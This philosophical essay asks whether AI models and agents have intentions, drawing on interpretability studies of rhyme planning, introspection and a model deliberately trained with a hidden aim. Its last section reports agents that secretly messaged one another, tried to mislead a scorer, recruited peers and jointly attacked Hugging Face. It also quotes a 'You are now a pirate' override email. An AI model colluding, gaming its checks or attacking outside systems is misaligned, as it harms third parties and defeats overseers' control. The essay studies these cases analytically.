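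In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the boldest position, that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question or made a suggestion, which they take to be literally true. They then argue that these abilities come with others, so anything that answers questions also knows things, and anything that acts also has intentions. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting words. That objection has an obvious weakness, since one could also say that a brain is just cells exchanging signals.

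This approach works less well for promises than for answers. If a chatbot says that Paris is the capital of France, we naturally say that it answered the question. If it writes "I will send the invoice tomorrow" and can't send anything, we might say that it promised, or only that it wrote what people write when they promise. Which description is correct is the point in dispute. We also say that the speaking clock tells us the time, without concluding that it knows the time. According to Freire and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever think the impression of talking to an agent soon faded with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that an impression that never fades may still be false, since a better imitation would produce a longer-lasting illusion.

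### One agent or a new one each time

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have intentions. They ask whether models have inner states that represent the world, and whether models have stable dispositions to act on those states. They find strong evidence of representation. For example, researchers found a record of the board inside a model trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for stable dispositions to act suggestive but inconclusive.

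They are unconvinced by the objection that a chatbot can only write, because a person who lived entirely through text messages could still have desires and plans, and some models now control robot arms. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously been the player receiving the offer. This might show that it plans, or it might be closer to the priming that affects people's grammar, which involves no plan.

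Goldstein and Levinstein take instability much more seriously. Small changes in wording can make a model behave very differently. The chatbot may promise the invoice for tomorrow if the client asks politely, but say that it cannot send email if he asks curtly. It is hard to credit the chatbot with a commitment that depends so much on how the client phrases his request.

On one view, each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals. One instance of a model might have the goal of winning at chess, and another, the next day, the goal of writing a good poem. This view makes sense of what happens within each conversation, but it has trouble explaining promises, because the instance that promised to send an invoice tomorrow won't be there tomorrow. The problem is smaller for an agent that keeps notes, because today's instance can leave instructions that tomorrow's will follow.

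Alternatively, the model may have had one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and chosen different words to achieve it. The chatbot would then have an intention, though not the one it announced. It would have said that it would send the invoice because the client wanted to hear that. An experimenter could check this with a version of Ward and colleagues' test, by arranging for the client to be content whatever the chatbot wrote and seeing whether it still made the promise. She would have to make sure that the words added to set this up didn't change the chatbot's behaviour by themselves.

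### Promising in character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we should understand chatbots as playing characters learned from human writing. When an actor playing a clerk says, "I will send the invoice tomorrow," the clerk intends to send it, but the actor doesn't. On their view, when a chatbot says the same thing, the intention likewise belongs to the helpful assistant the model is playing. Freire and colleagues favour this description because it lets people talk about what a chatbot says without supposing that there is a self behind it.

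Shanahan and his colleagues support their view with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object, say a teapot, and then answers questions about it. A chatbot will say it has thought of something and answer the questions sensibly. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may reveal a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. It had never settled on one. By Bratman's standard, it spoke as if it had made a decision when it hadn't.

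This is strong evidence about a chatbot that keeps no private notes, but it doesn't apply to every system. If a model writes "teapot" in a hidden file before the game begins and checks the file before each answer, it should reveal a teapot no matter how many times the user replays the end of the game. Similarly, the calendar entry determines when the invoice will go out, even if the sentence to the client might easily have said Friday.

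The comparison with actors is also harder to defend when a model can use tools. The clerk in the play never sends anything, but the agent sends a real invoice that a real client has to pay. Shanahan and his colleagues recognise that role-play can do real harm once a system has access to email or a bank account. If an actor says in character that he will burn down the theatre and then does so, he can hardly claim that only the character intended it.

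A defender of the role-play view can point out that an actor has aims outside the part, such as finishing the show and going home, and would drop the part if she smelled smoke. Nobody has shown that the model has any such aims, so perhaps there is only a part and no actor. This could mean that nobody intends anything, but it could equally mean that the character's intentions are the only ones there are and are real enough. It would help to know how easily the model can be made to drop the part. Suppose an agent is due to send an invoice at nine and receives a stranger's email saying "You are now a pirate." If the email stops it from sending the invoice, its commitment was shallow. If it ignores the email and sends the invoice on time, calling its commitment pretence explains very little.

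### Goals from training and goals from evolution

People don't choose their basic goals. They get hungry because hunger helped their ancestors survive and have children, and they learned tact from their parents' disapproval. So if a goal that comes from outside is not an agent's own, as in the Kantian argument, then most human goals are not people's own either.

Developers, unlike evolution, have a purpose in mind. But parents have purposes too, and developers don't always get the goal they wanted. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program ran past it to the end, even when the coin was directly in front of it, so by the behavioural test it had not intended to get the coin. Unlike a watch,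 which has only the purpose its maker gave it, the program had come to aim at the end of the level, a goal that nobody had chosen for it.

The Kantian can still argue that a living thing's goals keep it in existence. A bacterium that stops maintaining itself dies, whereas a language model goes on existing whatever it does. The most basic goals of organisms do keep them in existence, but people also pursue goals that endanger them, as Cordemoy noticed, and they do so intentionally.

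The American philosopher Derk Pereboom has described a harder case, in which neuroscientists secretly manipulate the brain of a man called Plum so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill a man called White. Pereboom uses the story to argue that Plum is not morally responsible. Whether or not Pereboom is right, Plum certainly intends to kill White. He might buy a gun, learn when White comes home and cancel his own dinner plans. So even if a goal from outside makes someone less free, it doesn't stop him from intending. The Kantian may reply that Plum was a living person with goals of his own before anyone interfered with him. But that reply returns to the claim that only living things can intend, which the story doesn't support.

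Upbringing differs from training in an important way, because adults can examine the goals they were brought up with and give some of them up. A translator whose parents taught her never to ask for money may decide this was bad advice and start sending her invoices on time. If models cannot do anything similar, they have less autonomy than she has. But intentions do not require this ability, since a two-year-old lacks it and can still intend to get a biscuit.

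### Consciousness and free will

Descartes would have found an unconscious intention unintelligible, because he counted as thought only what we are aware of in ourselves. Torres-Martínez (2024), in *A predictive human model of language challenges traditional views in linguistics*, similarly connects purposeful action with having a body and conscious experience, and holds that language models lack both. If he is right about the connection, most specialists would deny that current models have intentions. Freire and colleagues report that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 82% rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, AI researchers estimated a 1% chance that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that one would exist by 2100. These figures describe opinions,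 and there is no agreed theory of consciousness to base them on.

Intentions don't require constant awareness, since the translator still intends to send the invoice while she is in a dreamless sleep. Searle argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious, and hers will when she wakes up. By his standard, something that could never be conscious could not intend anything. But neither Bratman's description of what intentions do nor Ward and colleagues' definition includes how intentions feel. On those accounts, an unconscious agent could intend to send the invoice, although it wouldn't feel disappointed if the message bounced. The client can work out whether to expect his bill without knowing whether the agent is conscious, but the question matters much more to someone who wonders whether switching the agent off would be cruel.

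Intending to do something doesn't require free will. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint intends to hand it over, and an addict who hates his addiction may plan his next purchase carefully. If van Inwagen is right that free will is incompatible with determinism, and determinism is true, then nobody has free will, but people still make plans and carry them out. So the agent could intend to send the invoice without having free will. To judge whether it sent the invoice freely, a compatibilist would want to know more, such as whether it would have held the invoice back if it had learned that the translator had charged the client twice.

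## Experiments and incidents that bear on intentions in AI systems

The translator's client can judge only from a sentence, but researchers can also study the activity inside a model while it writes and the records of agents that have worked for days. Both kinds of evidence help distinguish having an intention from merely writing as if one had it.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme and make sense. A writer who didn't think ahead could easily reach the end of the line and find no word that did both. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, handles this. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote that his hunger "was like a starving rabbit".

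The units in a language model are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the model using units that often respond to a single idea, such as rabbits or words ending in "it". They used these units, which they called features, to work out how the model might have chosen a word, then tested their guess by turning the same features up or down in the original model.

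Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also planted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word in 70% of cases. In one poem about moonlight, the line originally ended with "the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" planted it ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit".

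If the model had improvised, activity at the line break shouldn't have mattered so much. In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" several words before "rabbit", so the model was preparing for its ending. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their tools missed some of its plans. The planting experiment shows that the model can write towards a target someone else has chosen, but not how often it chooses one itself.

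Other models seem to plan ahead less. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if one representation helps produce both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" can make a model write "an" instead of "a" before that word. When writing couplets, models often pick a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead unless researchers push them towards a particular word.

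Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of open models. In all three, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the end of the first line, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information to write the second. A researcher's tool may therefore extract information that a model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with the model trained on Othello moves. If its activity recorded only the list of moves, a tool that had learned the rules could still work out the board, even though the model itself did not represent it. To rule this out, researchers have to change the supposed record of the board and see whether the model plays differently. In contrast to Ma and Rui's result, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other models that resemble Haiku's, so it is still unclear how common they are.

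Even in Haiku, planning a rhyme falls short of intending to act. The "rabbit" features guide the words that lead up to "rabbit", much as Bratman thought intentions guide the steps towards a goal. But "habit" is active too, so the model may not have settled on either word, and the plan ends with the line. The plan also concerns only text. A chatbot could have "tomorrow" active from the start of the sentence "I will send the invoice tomorrow" but contain nothing that would lead it to send the invoice. At most, the model has a brief intention about its own output, like that of the crow that sets out to call three times.

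### One state behind several habits

A state that lasted through many conversations and affected what the model did in each would be a better candidate for a goal. Lindsey and colleagues found something like this in a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Developers often use a program called a reward model to score a language model's answers during training, and these programs can have odd biases. The researchers trained the model to exploit such biases, and it also exploited some that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

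After writing a one-line poem, the model usually added a rhyme about having written it. After listing some law schools, it urged the user to vote, or to call the emergency services if he saw a crime. It also named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features representing the reward models' preferences were active in all the model's conversations with users, including those where the preferences were irrelevant.

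Suppressing these features changed all three habits. The chance that the model would start the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%. In the conversation about law schools, the share of replies that mentioned the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that mentioned voting fell from 56% to 0%. The model's choice of the best ingredient for soup changed from chocolate to vegetables. However, most of the push towards chocolate came from other parts of the network, apparently because training had also taught the model to mention chocolate whenever it discussed recipes.

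This is much closer to what critics of Dennett want, because one lasting state contributed to several different actions. But that state might not be a goal. The features might represent only that assistants' answers contain certain oddities, and the model might write the oddities because it expects them. An experimenter could test whether the model aims for high scores from the reward model by telling it that a particular reward model gives lower scores to answers with chocolate, then seeing whether it leaves the chocolate out. Since the researchers put the aim there on purpose, their results don't show whether ordinary training produces such states.

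### Disowning a word

People who heard the wrong colour word through their headphones often took it for something they had said. Researchers can do a similar test on a chatbot by writing part of its reply. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

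A model could give this reply without knowing anything about its earlier state, because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. So Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the model's activity while it was reading the sentence. The text stayed the same, but the model became more likely to claim "bread" as its own. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, planting the matching concept reduced denials more than planting an unrelated one. Planting the matching concept after the answer had no similar effect.

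The model must therefore have been using some trace of what it had been about to say. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did this most clearly. But the word "intention" may suggest too much. Lindsey's simplest explanation is a mechanism that compares the word in the reply with the word the model had earlier been likely to write, and this could work even if the model had no purpose in saying any word. Such a mechanism would be useful to a chatbot because users sometimes write part of its reply themselves to get it to break its rules.

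The planted concept also led the model, once it had accepted "bread", to invent a reason why the word had come to mind, when in fact Lindsey had put it there. So the model could check a word against its earlier state but could not tell what had caused that state. People can make the same kind of mistake, as Spinoza's drunkard does when he is sure that he speaks from a free decision.

Lindsey also told models that he might plant a thought in them and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed a planted concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, none of the publicly released models he tested claimed to notice anything. He counted a report as a success only if the model mentioned the concept after saying that it had noticed a thought, because otherwise it might have learned about the concept from its own words. In one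 failed trial, the model said that it detected nothing, remarked that its state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then realised that something was odd.

These figures make a correct report far more informative than a denial. Suppose an experimenter plants a concept in half of the trials. If the model names it correctly, she can be almost certain that she planted it. If the model makes no correct report, the probability that she planted one is:

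(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

That is barely lower than her initial 50%. If models detect their own aims no better than they detect planted words, a chatbot's sincere statement that it has no hidden aim is very weak evidence that it has none.

Later studies confirm that models can notice interference but disagree about how much a model learns from it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models. These could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". The ability may therefore be closer to noticing an unexpected noise than to reading one's own thoughts. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms, with the best results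 when the model was in its trained assistant role. This suggests that models acquire the skill, or at least the habit of using it, mostly after they have learned to continue text.

Lindsey warns that the models still usually fail, that he used only a few wordings of each question, and that planted concepts never occur in ordinary use. The models may also have made up much of their descriptions of how a planted thought felt. He draws no conclusion about consciousness.

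In another of his experiments, models had to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activity represented aquariums more strongly when he told them to think about aquariums than when he told them not to, though some trace often remained even then. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the representation faded before the final stage of processing, so it had no effect on what the model wrote. A model can therefore represent something without expressing it, which a speaker must also be able to do to keep a thought to herself. But the instruction determined what to leave unsaid, so the experiment doesn't show a model deciding to keep quiet.

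### Saying one thing and doing another

Thomas Schmied and colleagues compared what models said they should do with what they did in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). Their models played a game with several slot machines whose average payouts they did not know. A good player has to try unfamiliar machines occasionally, in case one of them pays better than her favourite. A standard rule gives each machine a score and picks the highest:

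score = average payout so far + √(2 × ln(all pulls so far) ÷ pulls of this machine)

Suppose machine A has paid an average of 0.6 over ten pulls and machine B has paid 0.5 on its only pull. A scores about 1.29 and B about 2.69, so the player should try B again. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, to work through a rule of this kind before each move. The largest version reasoned correctly 87% of the time. When it did, it still chose the machine with the best record so far in 58% of cases, and the one it had calculated to be the better choice in only 21%.

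A person who did this might be weak-willed, having decided on B but given in to the attraction of A. The model probably never decided on B. It had learned both to write out calculations and to pick whichever option seemed to be winning, and nothing forced its choices to match its calculations. Either way, its statement about the best choice was a poor guide to what it would do, so the statement can't have expressed an intention in Bratman's sense. Schmied and colleagues made the model's choices match its statements more often by rewarding it for good results in the game. How closely a model's actions follow its words therefore depends on its training, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

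A model's account of what it has just done can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Inside the network, however, one set of features had estimated the sum while another determined that it ended in 5. In a different case, the model's written steps looked like the reasons for its answer, but it had worked backwards from an answer it was supposed to reach, inventing an intermediate result that would lead there.

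Intentions also have to last. In a 2025 study, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated trading task and then put them under pressure to pursue a competing one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version of the task. All the agents drifted from their goal to some extent, and this drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the text got longer.

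That tendency makes persistence hard to interpret. An agent that has bought shares in clean energy fifty times may buy them again because it still has the goal, or because the fifty earlier purchases make another one likely. A researcher could test this by changing the market so that the same goal required selling, since an agent that was only repeating itself would keep buying.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

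In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of computer-security tasks. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work. Stealing the answers seems to have been a weaker motive.

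The investigators based this claim about motive mainly on the agents' own words. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private chains of thought. Haiku explained its own arithmetic badly, so such reasoning may not always reveal what produced an action. The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts as a test.

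The three investigators also could not read so much text in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents involved. METR reports that the reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and may have made its reasons sound better than they were. The investigators checked samples by hand but expect that some errors remain.

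On the other hand, the agents seem to have had little reason to disguise their reasoning. Many wanted to mislead the scorer about what they had done, but they showed no interest in changing their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. What they wrote in private also matched what they did over several days, unlike Gemma 2's calculations, which didn't match its choice of slot machine.

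Their conduct also supports METR's conclusion. The trouble began mostly with agents whose tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they held these back because they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. An observer who knew only how the scorer worked would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop. To predict that they would keep looking for a way around the scorer, the observer would have needed to know what they believed about it.

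Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers, because they thought that having seen one would disqualify an agent later. A simple habit of grabbing any available answer would have led them to do the opposite. The warning makes sense if they had a plan and wanted others to be able to take part. By Bratman's standard, this is good evidence of something that works like an intention, because the warning ruled out an attractive option for the sake of a later step.

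The intention is less clear. A reader commenting on a post from Planned Obsolescence, the blog of one of the investigators, suggested that the system might just have been trying very hard to complete its task, using communication and concealment as means to that end. This explains why agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. It also fits the estimate that only 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, since agents with solvable tasks had less reason to cheat. But agents that finished quickly also had less time to find the others, so motive doesn't fully explain the difference.

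The reader's suggestion does not explain as easily why agents would put their own tasks at risk. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the other agents. Others sought recruits among agents with little time left, arguing that an agent already facing disqualification had nothing to lose. That argument removes a reason to refuse without giving one to agree, so an agent that cared only about its own result would have been indifferent.

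According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Alternatively, they may simply have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. For most of them, the assumption that agents follow the messages they receive would have predicted this nearly as well as any theory about the scorer. However, at least one agent refused after reasoning that another agent's actions looked malicious.

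Obedience can't explain the behavior of the agents that gave the orders. One of them took over from an earlier agent with the same task, received a summary of its work, and sent out hundreds of assignments covering several approaches. When it saw others duplicating work, it tried to coordinate them. Asking which approach looked most promising and which jobs were still undone would have helped predict the agent's next step much more than knowing what kind of message usually followed the last one.

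The plan also outlasted the agents' memory of it. Resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state, but it could still read the messages it had sent to the others and resume work. If there was a lasting intention here, it lay partly in those messages, just as the translator's agent stores its commitment in a calendar. We can't tell how firmly the agents held to it, because a large share of their runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish. The attack faded afterwards. The remaining agents had found little that helped them with the scorer, so they may have given up for a good reason, or there may have been too few of them left.

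Nobody had given the agents this goal. They had been told to use one particular weakness in each target and warned that any other method would fail. If agents had only their users' purposes, which is a premise of the Kantian argument, everything they did to get round the scorer would count as a malfunction. That description is reasonable from OpenAI's point of view, but it would not have helped anyone foresee that the agents would refuse to look at the answers.
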